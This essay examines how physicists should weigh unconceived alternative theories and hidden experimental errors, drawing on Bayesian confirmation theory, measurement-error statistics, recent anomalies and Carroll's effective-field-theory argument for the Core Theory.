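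In 1992 the philosopher of physics John Earman considered how to assign a probability to a newly formulated theory. One option is "shaving off", which moves some of the catch-all's probability to the new theory and keeps the older theories' probabilities the same. Earman worried that later theories would then start with lower and lower probabilities. If the catch-all begins with 10% and each new theory gets half of what is left, the first gets 5% and the tenth about 0.01%. Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability, but there is no good reason to penalise a theory for being formulated late. The other option is to reset all the probabilities, which is fairer to the new theory but gives scientists no rule for choosing the new numbers.

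Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed Shimony's idea into *open-minded Bayesianism*. They imagine a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the safety rules and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The chance of this is 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen follows the rules and 1 in 3,125 if it doesn't. If she considered the two possibilities equally likely before the tests, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen doesn't follow the rules.

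Then she realizes that the test strips might be contaminated, which would make five positive results certain. If she gives this possibility the same starting probability as the other two, the probability of a careless kitchen falls to about 0.03%. Her earlier figure was correct only on the assumption that one of her two original explanations was true.

Wenmackers and Romeijn think she should treat all her probabilities as depending on that assumption. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she gives it a starting probability as though she had thought of it from the beginning, works out how well it fits the evidence she already has, and scales down the probabilities of the others without changing their ratios. This is a clear and honest way to do the calculation, but it doesn't give her a probability that something is missing from the list.

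The inspector did have a warning, because the result had only a 1 in 3,125 chance even under the better of her two hypotheses. When every listed theory fits the evidence badly, there is good reason to look for another. Astronomers had such a warning when they found that Mercury's orbit did not quite match Newton's law. But a theory can fit all the available evidence and still have a rival nobody has thought of, as Newton's law did before measurements were precise enough to reveal the mismatch.

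An ordinary Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the true one will, with enough data, make nearly the same predictions as that hypothesis. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses this guarantee, because people can keep adding false hypotheses tailored to fit the existing data. The paper restores a form of the guarantee, partly by giving new hypotheses no special credit for fitting old data.

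That is a sensible precaution against tailoring, but if applied strictly, it would have denied Einstein credit for explaining Mercury's orbit. His formula had no adjustable parameters, so the old evidence should count in his favor.

Bayesians normally change only the beliefs that new information affects. When a person thinks of a new possibility, applying this maxim means keeping the probabilities of the old ones in the same ratio. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this is not a general requirement, because a new idea can change the relative probabilities of the old ones.

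Suppose an astronomer considers dark matter twice as likely as a change in the law of gravity, but she knows of only one kind of particle that dark matter could be. If someone describes a second kind that is just as plausible, she has a reason to raise the probability of dark matter relative to that of a change in gravity, and she would be mistaken to keep the old ratio. In other work, Steele and Stefánsson suggest that a person who expects to discover new possibilities can include in her plans a catch-all that represents her view of what she might be missing.

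Philosophers still disagree about the right rule. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) separates the change into two steps, first revising the list of possibilities and then deciding how to spread probability over it. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks that ordinary Bayesianism needs no amendment and that a catch-all is not defective. On her view, someone who thinks of a new theory has learned to draw finer distinctions among possibilities that their beliefs already covered.

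These proposals are mostly about how to divide probability once a new theory arrives. None of them gives a number for how much probability a physicist should reserve beforehand.

### The no-alternatives argument

If physicists can't find a better theory than the Standard Model, that might be because few alternatives exist. In 2015 the philosophers Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger turned this idea into a mathematical argument. Dawid was particularly interested in string theory, which many physicists trust although no experiment has confirmed it.

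They consider a theory that fits the existing data and meets the other requirements of its field, and ask whether it is empirically adequate, meaning that its predictions are correct. The argument is therefore about whether the theory will reach a limit beyond the tested range, and leaves open whether it describes correctly what exists. Its main assumptions are:

1. The number of acceptable alternatives is uncertain, and at least two different numbers are possible.
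2. The more alternatives there are, the less likely the theory is to be adequate.
3. The more alternatives there are, the less likely scientists are to search hard and find none.
4. A failed search bears on the theory's adequacy only through what it implies about the number of alternatives.
5. How hard it is to find alternatives doesn't depend on how many there are.

A failed search makes the theory more probable, provided that assumptions 2 and 3 hold strictly for at least one pair of numbers that are both possible. The proof is valid, but it doesn't determine the size of the increase, which can be tiny.

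Suppose the theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or nine. If it has none, it is certainly adequate, and if it has nine, its chance of being adequate is one in ten. Its probability of being adequate is therefore 55% before scientists search for alternatives. The search is bound to fail if there are none, but if there are nine, the chance that it fails depends on how good scientists are at finding them.

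| Chance of missing all nine alternatives | Probability of the theory after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95.7% |
| 90% | 57.4% |

Scientists learn a great deal from not finding an alternative if they would almost certainly have found one that existed, but very little if they would probably have missed all nine. Stanford's history is most damaging here because, even if it doesn't show that alternatives exist, it suggests that scientists often miss them, which weakens the evidence from a failed search. The conservatism he describes would weaken it further, since a community that discourages radical ideas may fail to find them for that reason alone.

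Dawid and his colleagues recognise that a failed search may only show that the problem is hard. Suppose the 5% and 90% figures in the example are equally likely to be right. The failed search then raises the theory's probability from 55% to 71%, but also raises the probability that alternatives are hard to find from 50% to 64%. To separate the two explanations, Dawid looks at the record of similar theories. Physicists trusted the Standard Model's prediction of the Higgs boson partly because they had no good alternative, and experimenters found the particle in 2012. For similar reasons, many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the partner particles predicted by supersymmetry, but it has not.

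Some critics reject the first assumption. Van Fraassen's remark might suggest that there are infinitely many acceptable alternatives, and someone who is sure of that learns nothing about their number from a failed search. Others object to the word "confirmation". The physicist Carlo Rovelli has complained that Bayesians use it for any increase in probability, however small, while scientists normally use it for evidence strong enough to make a theory reliable.

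Martins thinks theoretical arguments of this kind only help people choose their starting probabilities and can't replace data. He also points out that a full Bayesian calculation would have to include every possible theory, and nobody knows how to estimate the error from leaving some out. The no-alternatives argument is meant to get around this by treating a failed search for alternatives as data. That is reasonable, since the search could have succeeded. But the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed, which is nearly as hard to estimate as the number of missing theories.

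### Unseen species

Biologists can estimate how likely they are to find a new species. Suppose someone has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 30 of them are the only ones of their species in the collection. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species at 30/1,000, or 3%. If the butterflies were caught in random order, each was equally likely to be the last. The last one was a new species when it was caught only if no other butterfly in the collection is of the same species, which is true of 30 out of 1,000.

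The method estimates the probability of something nobody has seen without describing it, which the catch-all requires. However, it depends on seeing some kinds more than once, and scientists don't normally invent the same theory twice. If each theory counts once, every theory is the only one of its kind, and the estimate is always 100%. For example, Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity would give two out of two.

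Independent discoveries provide some repeats. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection, and three groups of physicists proposed the Higgs mechanism in 1964. Someone could list such proposals in a field and work out what share had only one inventor. But physicists read the same papers and learn the same mathematics, so their ideas are not a random sample of those they might have had. Those who find their idea already published often publish nothing, which hides the repeats. The estimate would also give only the chance that the next proposal is new, and most new proposals in physics turn out to be wrong.

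## How often do unsuspected errors defeat precise results in physics?

A hidden fault in an experiment is an unknown unknown until somebody finds it, often because a better experiment gives a different answer. We can count the faults that have been found, though not the theories that physicists have failed to imagine. Physicists have measured some quantities dozens of times, so there is a long record of their errors and of the uncertainties they estimated.

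Physicists express the uncertainty in a measurement as a standard error, the number after the ± sign. If errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a measurement falls within one standard error of the true value about 68% of the time. It misses by more than five standard errors, or 5 sigma, about 6 times in 10 million.

### The speed of light

*Scientific Method, Statistical Method, Speed of Light* points out that the speed of light is one of the very few cases in which we know the right answer. Since 1983 it has been fixed at exactly 299,792.458 kilometres per second, because the definition of the metre depends on it. In 1876 the French physicist Marie Alfred Cornu measured 300,400, give or take 300. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, describe how he spent 75 pages on possible errors in his method and argued that each was small enough for a result accurate to 0.1%,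 but his result was off by 0.2%.

In the 1930s several measurements of the speed of light were wrong by nearly the same amount. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, reports that a team started by Albert Michelson published a value of 299,774 ± 6 km/s in 1935. Three later measurements by another method gave 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended 299,776 ± 4, which is four standard errors too low. Engineers who used radar to locate aircraft during the Second World War found that this value gave the wrong distances. In 1949 Carl Aslakson, who was adapting such a system for surveying, calculated the speed from known distances and got 299,792.4.

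Birge's later explanation was that an experimenter whose result is far from the accepted value looks for mistakes and corrects them until the result is close to that value. "Then he stops!" Birge wrote. Physicists call the resulting agreement a *bandwagon effect*. Because of it, several experiments can agree closely and still all be wrong, even when they use different methods.

The speed of light was not unusual. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff showed that physicists had often understated their errors. According to Isaac's summary, the stated errors in the recommended constants kept shrinking, but new values often fell outside the earlier margins. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron, for example, was off by three standard errors because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Before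 1973, six measurements of a quantity that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard errors, and Henrion and Fischhoff knew of no explanation.

The statistician W. J. Youden had made a similar complaint in *Systematic Errors in Physical Constants*. He wrote that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the stated errors. He thought the stated errors had no more to do with the real errors than "the neatness of ..." did.

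### 41,000 measurements

The largest count comes from David Bailey, a physicist at the University of Toronto. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. If the two values are x₁ and x₂ and their standard errors are u₁ and u₂, the size of the disagreement is:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

A z of 5 means that the two results are five combined standard errors apart. Bailey found these rates of disagreement:

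| Type of measurement | More than 3 standard errors apart | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 23% | 12% |
| Fundamental constants | 14% | 7.8% |
| Nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Normal distribution | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

The 12% comes from studies in which many laboratories tested the same thing, such as a polluted sample or a standard weight, without knowing the expected answer. Much of this work was chemistry, so the figure is a poor guide to physics as a whole. Particle physicists have a better record, but that may be partly because they usually know what answer to expect. Bailey found that physics results published close together in time agreed better than those published far apart, which is the pattern a bandwagon effect would produce.

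Some of the causes were simple. One laboratory reported a radioactivity of 139,352 units in a water sample whose true value was about 31. Other causes were much harder to foresee. For the first five years of CERN's Large Electron–Positron collider, nobody there suspected that current leaking from nearby railway lines was disturbing its magnets. A German team's 1996 measurement of the strength of gravity was 50 standard errors from the accepted value, and it took eight years to find the faulty assumption about one component. At an American laboratory, a ring that held samples in place slipped slowly for 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive half-lives.

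Bailey considers several other explanations for the high rates. Old, crude work isn't the main explanation, since leaving out measurements from before 2000 makes little difference in most of the groups. Journals' preference for striking results isn't enough to explain the rates either, because if errors were normally distributed, journals would have to reject millions of studies for every false 5-sigma result they published.

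Bailey's explanation is that researchers look for hidden errors by changing the conditions and seeing whether the result changes. This usually exposes a large error, but it misses one that affects every check equally, as can happen when the same people run the checks with the same equipment. Even when leading national laboratories compare well-understood standards by similar methods, he estimates that about 1 result in 1,000 is off by more than 5 sigma. That is far better than 12%, but more than a thousand times the rate a normal distribution predicts.

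### Allowing for errors nobody has found

Hatfield compares two methods of widening error estimates to allow for unknown faults. Both are based on how well several independent measurements of a quantity agree. In the first, which William Press published in 1996, each measurement is either good or bad, and a bad one provides no information. Nobody has to know which ones are bad, because the calculation covers every combination of good and bad measurements, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. The second method, by José Luis Bernal and John Peacock (2018), assumes that every measurement contains some information, but that its value may have shifted by an unknown amount and its stated error may be too small.

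Hatfield tried both methods on three measurements of how often two photons turn into an electron and its antiparticle. An ordinary analysis put the true rate between 2% and 11% below the Standard Model's prediction, with 90% confidence, which would count against the theory. But two of the three measurements differed by almost four standard errors, so at least one of them probably had a hidden fault. Press's method widened the range to between 0.25 and nearly 5 times the predicted rate, and the other method widened it to between 0.4 and 2.5 times. Both ranges include the prediction, but they are so wide that they would also include the predictions of some very different theories.

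A more serious limit of the two methods is that they can't detect an error that all the measurements share, because they use disagreement between measurements to detect hidden errors. They would have shown little wrong with the measurements of the speed of light in 1942. When there is only one measurement, the methods have to rely on how similar estimates turned out in the past.

Hatfield's example of this is the laser energy needed for fusion ignition, the point at which a fuel pellet releases more energy than the laser delivers. He made up an estimate of 10 megajoules, which was close to the estimates of the time. The widened 90% ranges were 7 to 33 megajoules and 4 to 73 megajoules. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California achieved ignition with about 2 megajoules, below both ranges.

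There is also a case for leaving error estimates narrow. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, asks whether they should favour safety or precision. According to Isaac, the international body that sets the rules for measurement rejects large, arbitrary allowances for unknown unknowns, because scientists should be able to justify each part of a stated error. I think this is right for publishing a measurement. If Birge had written ± 20 instead of ± 4, his range would have covered the later results, but physicists would have had less warning that something was wrong. Someone deciding how far to trust the measurement still needs the wider margin.

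### When the argument itself may be wrong

Calculations can contain hidden errors too. Ord and colleagues imagine a report which concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. This is really the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The first half adds only about one in a billion, so the total risk is about a thousand times what the report calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

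A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals checked their papers as closely as the top journals do. The rate in physics may be lower, but a long argument has more places for an error. One argument for the safety of an American particle collider had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, far greater than the risk the argument was meant to rule out.

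A flaw can be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. An omission also caused Kelvin's mistake about the age of the Earth.

Careless use of the formula would make it impossible to be very sure of anything. *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain* objects that we can be more than 99.99% sure that 53 is prime, and that some claims deserve odds of over a million to one. Checking 53 only requires seeing that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it. Some people reply, probably correctly, that nobody could make 10,000 claims of this kind without a slip, but most of the slips would come from boredom and fatigue, which are not much of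 a reason to doubt the first claim.

Confidence based on a long calculation is different because the calculation may be carried out incorrectly. *probability a number is prime* (2010) discusses whether to believe the error probability of a test for very large primes, which can be below 1 in 10⁵⁰. A fault in the program or the computer is far more likely than that.

A tiny probability can also be reasonable when a flaw in the argument for it would not change the probability on average. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a lottery with a billion players, one of whom is Bob. Someone may be wrong about how the lottery works, and it may even be rigged, but there is no reason to think it is rigged in favour of Bob, so his chance of winning is still one in a billion.

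P(X | not-A), the chance of outcome X if argument A fails, is often the important number. For an unfamiliar danger, this is about as hard to estimate as the chance of a result under the catch-all hypothesis. It is easier to estimate for satellite clocks, because even if general relativity turned out to be mistaken, engineers would still have decades of records of the clocks running at the predicted rate.

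Independent arguments help in the same way. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and his colleagues praise a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole because it gave several arguments for safety. Established physics implies that such a hole would evaporate at once. Even if it didn't, cosmic rays would have been making similar holes for billions of years, and any that could quickly destroy the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But the chances can be multiplied only if the flaws are unrelated, and the measurements of the speed of light show how easily people can overestimate independence.

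### When an experiment contradicts a theory

Bailey's rates make a large difference to how we should react when a measurement disagrees with a prediction. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 1% chance that a theory fails in a way that a certain experiment would reveal. The experiment then disagrees with the theory by more than 5 sigma. If errors were normal, Bayes' rule would make the physicist more than 99.9% sure that the theory had failed. If experiments produce such errors 2.4% of the time, as pairs of particle-physics measurements do, the figure is:

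0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.024) ≈ 30%

An experimental mistake is still the most likely explanation. If a second experiment finds the same disagreement, the probability that it is real rises to about 95%, provided the two experiments' errors are independent. If one error in ten affects both experiments, it rises only to about 78%. The 2.4% figure describes disagreements between two measurements, so it is a rough guide to disagreements between a measurement and a theory, but the gap between 30% and 99.9% would still be large if the figure were somewhat different.

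In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos had travelled 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in Italy and arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The result was a 6-sigma conflict with relativity. Most physicists expected to find a mistake, partly because neutrinos from an exploding star had reached the Earth within hours of its light in 1987. Those neutrinos had much lower energies than OPERA's, but at the speed OPERA reported they would have arrived about four years before the light. Within months the OPERA team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable and a faulty clock.

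The case of the W boson, one of the particles that carry the weak force, is less clear. Pierce (2022), in *Experiments Find That The W Boson Is Heavier Than Expected*, reports a mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 million electronvolts, which physicists obtained after years of analysing data from CDF, an American detector that shut down in 2011. The Standard Model predicts about 80,357, a difference of nearly 7 sigma. Dorigo (2022), in *Is The CDF W Mass Measurement A Nail In The SM Coffin?*, answers that it is not.

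This doubt now looks justified. In 2024 physicists on CERN's CMS experiment measured the W boson's mass as 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, which agrees with the Standard Model. Their result differs from the CDF value by more than five combined standard errors, so at least one team has almost certainly overlooked something. The CMS Collaboration's *The W boson's simplest decay into hadrons* describes a search for a rare decay that would provide another way to measure the mass. Present measurements use decays into leptons, such as electrons, so the new method would help check for errors they may share.

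Physicists studying the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, now suspect some older experiments rather than the theory. A muon wobbles in a magnetic field, and for about 20 years the measured rate seemed slightly different from the prediction. According to Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026), the old prediction was partly inferred from other experiments. In 2021, a new calculation based on theory instead of those data matched the measured wobble much better. Fermilab, the American laboratory that measured the wobble, published its final and most precise result in 2025, and the conflict with the Standard Model seems to be over. But the older calculations still look valid, so physicists now have to explain why the data behind them give a different answer.

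The discovery that neutrinos have mass shows that the theory is sometimes at fault. From the late 1960s, the chemist Raymond Davis counted neutrinos from the Sun with a tank of cleaning fluid in a mine. He found only about a third as many as expected. Many physicists suspected his experiment or the model of the Sun, but other kinds of detector also found too few. In 2001 and 2002, physicists at a Canadian detector showed that the full number was arriving, but that most had changed on the way into types Davis couldn't detect. Neutrinos can change like this only if they have mass, and the Standard Model had treated them as massless. Their mass is still unknown, but in 2025 physicists on the KATRIN experiment in Germany showed that it is less than a millionth of the electron's.

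The evidence for changing dark energy is at an earlier stage. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) notes that the signal came from combining DESI's map with other data, and that a 2026 result has shifted part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. In September, Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) reported that a new catalogue of exploding stars favoured change again. Others had used such stars to question whether the universe's expansion is speeding up at all. Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reports that a new analysis in June found that it is, to astronomers' relief.

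| Conflict | Largest reported gap | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing solar neutrinos | About two-thirds of those expected | The Standard Model was wrong about neutrino mass |
| Faster-than-light neutrinos | 6 sigma | Equipment faults |
| Mass of the W boson | 7 sigma | A later measurement agrees with the theory |
| Muon's magnetism | About 5 sigma | A new calculation agrees with the theory |
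| Changing dark energy | 4.2 sigma | Unsettled |

The number of sigmas was a poor guide to which conflicts would last. The missing neutrinos stood out because the shortfall was large and detectors working on different principles all found it. Dark energy that changes over time has some similar support, since the evidence comes from several kinds of observation. But the discrepancy is small and appears only when datasets are combined, so a hidden error in one of them could create much of it. I would therefore treat a 3- or 4-sigma preference for changing dark energy as a good reason to collect more data, but not yet as a reason to expect the cosmological constant to be overturned.

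### Do these error rates apply to theories?

Bailey's rates of 2.4% and 12% come from thousands of similar cases, in which the errors have similar causes, such as faulty equipment and checks that weren't independent. Newton's law of gravity failed because it was only an approximation, not because of an error of this kind. The two rates are therefore not the chances that the Standard Model and general relativity, respectively, will fail.

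These rates of unsuspected error make a single conflict with an established theory less alarming, since a mistake is usually more likely than a failure of the theory. They also make agreement with the theory slightly less reassuring, because experimenters search harder for mistakes when a result contradicts the theory than when it confirms it. A small failure of the theory could therefore stay hidden for years, as the error in the measured speed of light did.

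That error was large compared with the stated margin but only about one part in 18,000 of the speed of light. Most hidden errors in precise physics are like this. They can make a theory seem accurate to one more decimal place than it is, but they can't easily hide a failure that would matter to an engineer. A cautious person would therefore assume that a theory's predictions have been confirmed only to within several times the stated error, and would allow a wider margin if all the tests used the same method.

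## Can current physics say where it will stop working?

Even after a generous allowance for hidden errors, current physics is extremely accurate under ordinary conditions. The American physicist Sean Carroll goes further in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), arguing that physicists already know all the laws underlying everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology. These laws make up the *Core Theory*, the physicist Frank Wilczek's name for the Standard Model combined with general relativity. Carroll uses the theory for weak gravitational fields.

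In *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*, Carroll claims that the Core Theory will not fail inside its tested range. It could still fail beyond that range, and a successor could replace its account of what exists. Carroll expects physicists to need new laws for dark matter, the Big Bang and quantum gravity. He also does not claim that anyone fully understands turbulence, photosynthesis or consciousness, and he compares knowing the underlying laws to knowing the rules of chess without being a grandmaster.

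A long record of success might support the same claim, but Carroll also argues that a quantum field theory, unlike earlier kinds of theory, specifies the conditions under which it should be accurate.

### How an unknown particle becomes a small correction

Particle physicists measure energy in electronvolts (eV). A chemical reaction involves less than about 10 eV per molecule, while the Large Hadron Collider collides protons at about 10¹³ eV. Higher-energy collisions probe shorter distances, with 10¹¹ eV corresponding to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly 1/400 of a proton's radius.

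Fermi's theory of beta decay, in the form physicists gave it in the 1950s, illustrates why physics at such short distances has so little effect on ordinary matter. The theory treats the decay as an event at a single point. In fact the particles exchange a W boson, which nobody detected until 1983. If M is the W's mass, written as an energy, and E is the energy that the exchange carries, the strength of the process depends on:

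1/(M² − E²) = (1/M²) × (1 + E²/M² + E⁴/M⁴ + …)

The factor 1/M² is constant, so physicists could measure the overall strength of the decay without knowing that the W existed. The W's other effects are in the correction terms. M is about 8 × 10¹⁰ eV and a typical beta decay releases about 10⁶ eV, so the first correction is less than two parts in ten billion. Fermi's account of what happens in the decay was wrong, but the mistake hardly affected his predictions at these energies.

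Physicists could also use the measured constant to estimate where the theory would fail. Its predicted effects grow with energy and become impossibly large at around 10¹¹ eV. Koberinski (2024), in *The Breakdown of Effective Field Theory in Particle Physics*, counts this as a success for the method because the W and Z bosons have masses just below that energy.

An *effective field theory* applies the same reasoning when nobody knows what the heavy particles are.

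1. Physicists choose a *cutoff*, Λ, an energy above which the theory makes no claim.
2. To predict how particles scatter, they have to add up contributions from all the ways the fields could vary. If the sum includes variations of unlimited energy, it gives infinite answers, so they separate the variations above the cutoff from those below it.
3. An experiment below the cutoff cannot produce the heavy particles. Their influence appears only as changes to constants that physicists measure anyway, such as the electron's charge, and as extra interactions among the familiar particles.
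4. Physicists write down every extra interaction that the theory's symmetries allow. The list is infinite, but an interaction with coefficient c/Λⁿ has an effect of only about c(E/Λ)ⁿ at energy E. They usually assume that c is not very far from 1.

In the Standard Model, the only extra interaction with n = 1 gives neutrinos mass. Steven Weinberg, whose 1979 work changed many physicists' view of quantum field theory, took the discovery that neutrinos change type as support for this picture. *Emergence* (2025) quotes his estimate that the cutoff is near 10²⁵ eV. Squaring the Higgs field's energy scale, 2.5 × 10¹¹ eV, and dividing by this cutoff gives a predicted mass of roughly 0.006 eV. Experiments imply that at least one neutrino has a mass of at least 0.05 eV, so the estimate needs a somewhat lower cutoff or a larger c. Neutrinos could also get their mass in other ways.

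The remaining corrections depend on the square of E/Λ or a higher power. Carroll uses a cautious cutoff of 10¹¹ eV, well below the highest energies colliders have reached.

| Conditions | Energy | (E/Λ)² |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 10 eV | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Nuclear reactions | 10⁷ eV | 10⁻⁸ |
| Carroll's upper bound for everyday life | 10⁹ eV | 10⁻⁴ |
| The cutoff | 10¹¹ eV | 1 |

Unknown physics above the cutoff should therefore change a chemical reaction by about one part in 10²⁰. This figure is the size of an effect, not the probability that Carroll is wrong. That probability depends mostly on whether the method applies at all, just as when a safety report estimates a very low risk, most of the real risk can come from the chance that its argument is flawed.

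A tiny correction can also build up. A neutrino's mass is far too small to noticeably affect a single collision, but over the 150 million kilometres from the Sun it helps change most of the neutrinos that Raymond Davis was looking for into other types. Neutrinos can travel that far undisturbed because they hardly interact with anything, which is also why nobody notices them in everyday life.

### What Newton's law lacked

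Newton's law of gravity contains no energy or distance at which it should fail. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, shows how an astronomer could have added one. If m is the mass of the Sun and r a planet's distance from it, the planet's acceleration would be:

(Gm/r²) × [1 + a₁(r₀/r) + a₂(r₀/r)² + …]

Astronomers would have to determine the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on, and the distance r₀, by observation. The corrections are negligible far outside r₀, but close to it they all become important at once. Nobody could measure infinitely many coefficients, so the theory would stop being useful for prediction there.

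For the Sun, r₀ is about 3 kilometres, and at Mercury's average distance r₀/r is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. But r₀ can't be calculated from Newton's original law, because no combination of its masses and the constant G is a length. Getting a length also requires a speed, which in relativity is the speed of light. So nobody in 1850 could have worked out from the law itself that Mercury lay outside its tested range.

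This difference is real, but some of it comes from how people treat their theories. Physicists also once regarded the Standard Model as a candidate for a fundamental theory, and only later began to treat it as the first few terms of a longer series. Adding a series of corrections to Newton's law would not have been foolproof. Rivat's version includes only corrections that depend on distance, but relativity also adds terms of similar size that depend on the planet's speed. An astronomer who assumed that speed was irrelevant would have left those terms out.

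### Six premises

We can set out Carroll's argument for the Core Theory as six premises.

1. Everyday events consist of interactions between particles at energies below about 10⁹ eV.
2. An effective field theory is the right kind of theory for those energies.
3. In such a theory, unknown physics above the cutoff makes only small corrections.
4. Experiments have confirmed the Core Theory throughout the everyday range and up to the cutoff.
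5. Any undiscovered particle below the cutoff interacts too weakly with ordinary matter, or disappears too quickly, to make a difference.
6. Any undiscovered force is too weak or too short in range to make a difference.

The first premise needs a small correction because cosmic rays constantly send particles called muons through our bodies, with an average energy of about 4 × 10⁹ eV. Even for these, the squared ratio is only 0.0016. The third premise follows mathematically if the second is right. The fourth depends on induction. An effective field theory limits the effects of unknown physics at higher energies, but it cannot exclude a law that changes on a particular date, like the 2040 law.

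The fifth premise rests on *crossing symmetry*, which in quantum field theory connects different processes involving the same particles. If an unknown particle X can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle must also be able to collide and turn into an X and an anti-X, and physicists can calculate one rate from the other. So if X affected ordinary matter appreciably, colliders with enough energy should have produced it. Experimenters have looked for such particles at many energies.

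The Z boson provides an especially good check. Some Z bosons decay into neutrinos, which escape the detectors. Each additional kind of light neutrino would make the Z decay faster and widen the spread in its measured mass. From this spread and related measurements, physicists calculated that the number of kinds is 2.9840 ± 0.0082. Three kinds fit well, but a fourth would be more than 120 standard errors away, and hidden errors like those David Bailey found in physics are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The result applies only to neutrinos that are lighter than half the Z's mass and interact with it in the usual way. A particle that doesn't interact with the Z could escape this test, although it would still have to escape the others.

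Dark matter may well consist of particles that pass through us all the time. Carroll's argument allows this because the particles would interact so rarely that a detector holding ten tonnes of xenon can run for years before recording one convincing event.

For the sixth premise, experimenters hang weights from a thin fibre and look for a slight twist that known forces cannot explain. They have found that a new force between ordinary objects must be weaker than gravity if its range is more than about a tenth of a millimetre. Over the distance to the Moon, it must be less than a billionth as strong as gravity. The limits are much looser at very short ranges. But gravity between two protons is about 10³⁶ times weaker than the electric force between them, so even a force a million times stronger than gravity would make no practical difference to an atom. We notice gravity because the whole Earth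 pulls on us, and a force with a very short range could not add up that way.

Carroll summarised these points in a diagram in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge*, a post on his site Preposterous Universe. The diagram has no arrow to everyday life from dark matter or other new particles, and the only path from a deeper theory goes through the Core Theory. One reader objected that a new particle might affect everyday life by leading a physicist to drink a beer to celebrate finding it. Another replied that everything from the light of the physicist's screen onwards obeys the known laws. That is true, but the particle still had to affect the detector. Carroll's claim is therefore safest if it excludes instruments built to find new physics and any future technology that depends on their discoveries.

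### An error in the framework

The second premise matters most. Its main support is Weinberg's argument that any theory satisfying quantum mechanics, special relativity and a form of locality will look like a quantum field theory at low enough energies. Locality here means that experiments far apart do not affect each other's results. Quantum mechanics does allow correlations between distant particles, but nobody can use them to send a signal. Physicists have tested all three principles extensively, but the calculation of 10⁻²⁰ assumes them, so it cannot show how likely they are to fail.

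The list of allowed interactions also depends on which symmetries physicists assume. Until the 1950s they assumed that the laws of nature would be the same in a mirror. In 1956 the theorists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had checked this for the weak force. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then found that radioactive cobalt nuclei emit electrons mostly in one direction relative to their spin, which a mirror would reverse. The violation was large and occurred at ordinary nuclear energies.

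Parity violation was outside the tested range because nobody had compared weak decays with their mirror images. Physicists could not have identified this gap from an energy scale alone. They have since checked many more symmetries, so a similar surprise is less likely now, but they can only check the symmetries they have thought of.

Carroll acknowledges loopholes in his argument. Quantum mechanics itself is a possible one, since physicists still disagree about what happens during a measurement. He finds the standard account unsatisfying but notes that it fits all the data. Another possibility is that matter obeys different laws in complicated arrangements such as brains, whereas Carroll's view requires electrons to follow the same equations in a rock and in a human heart.

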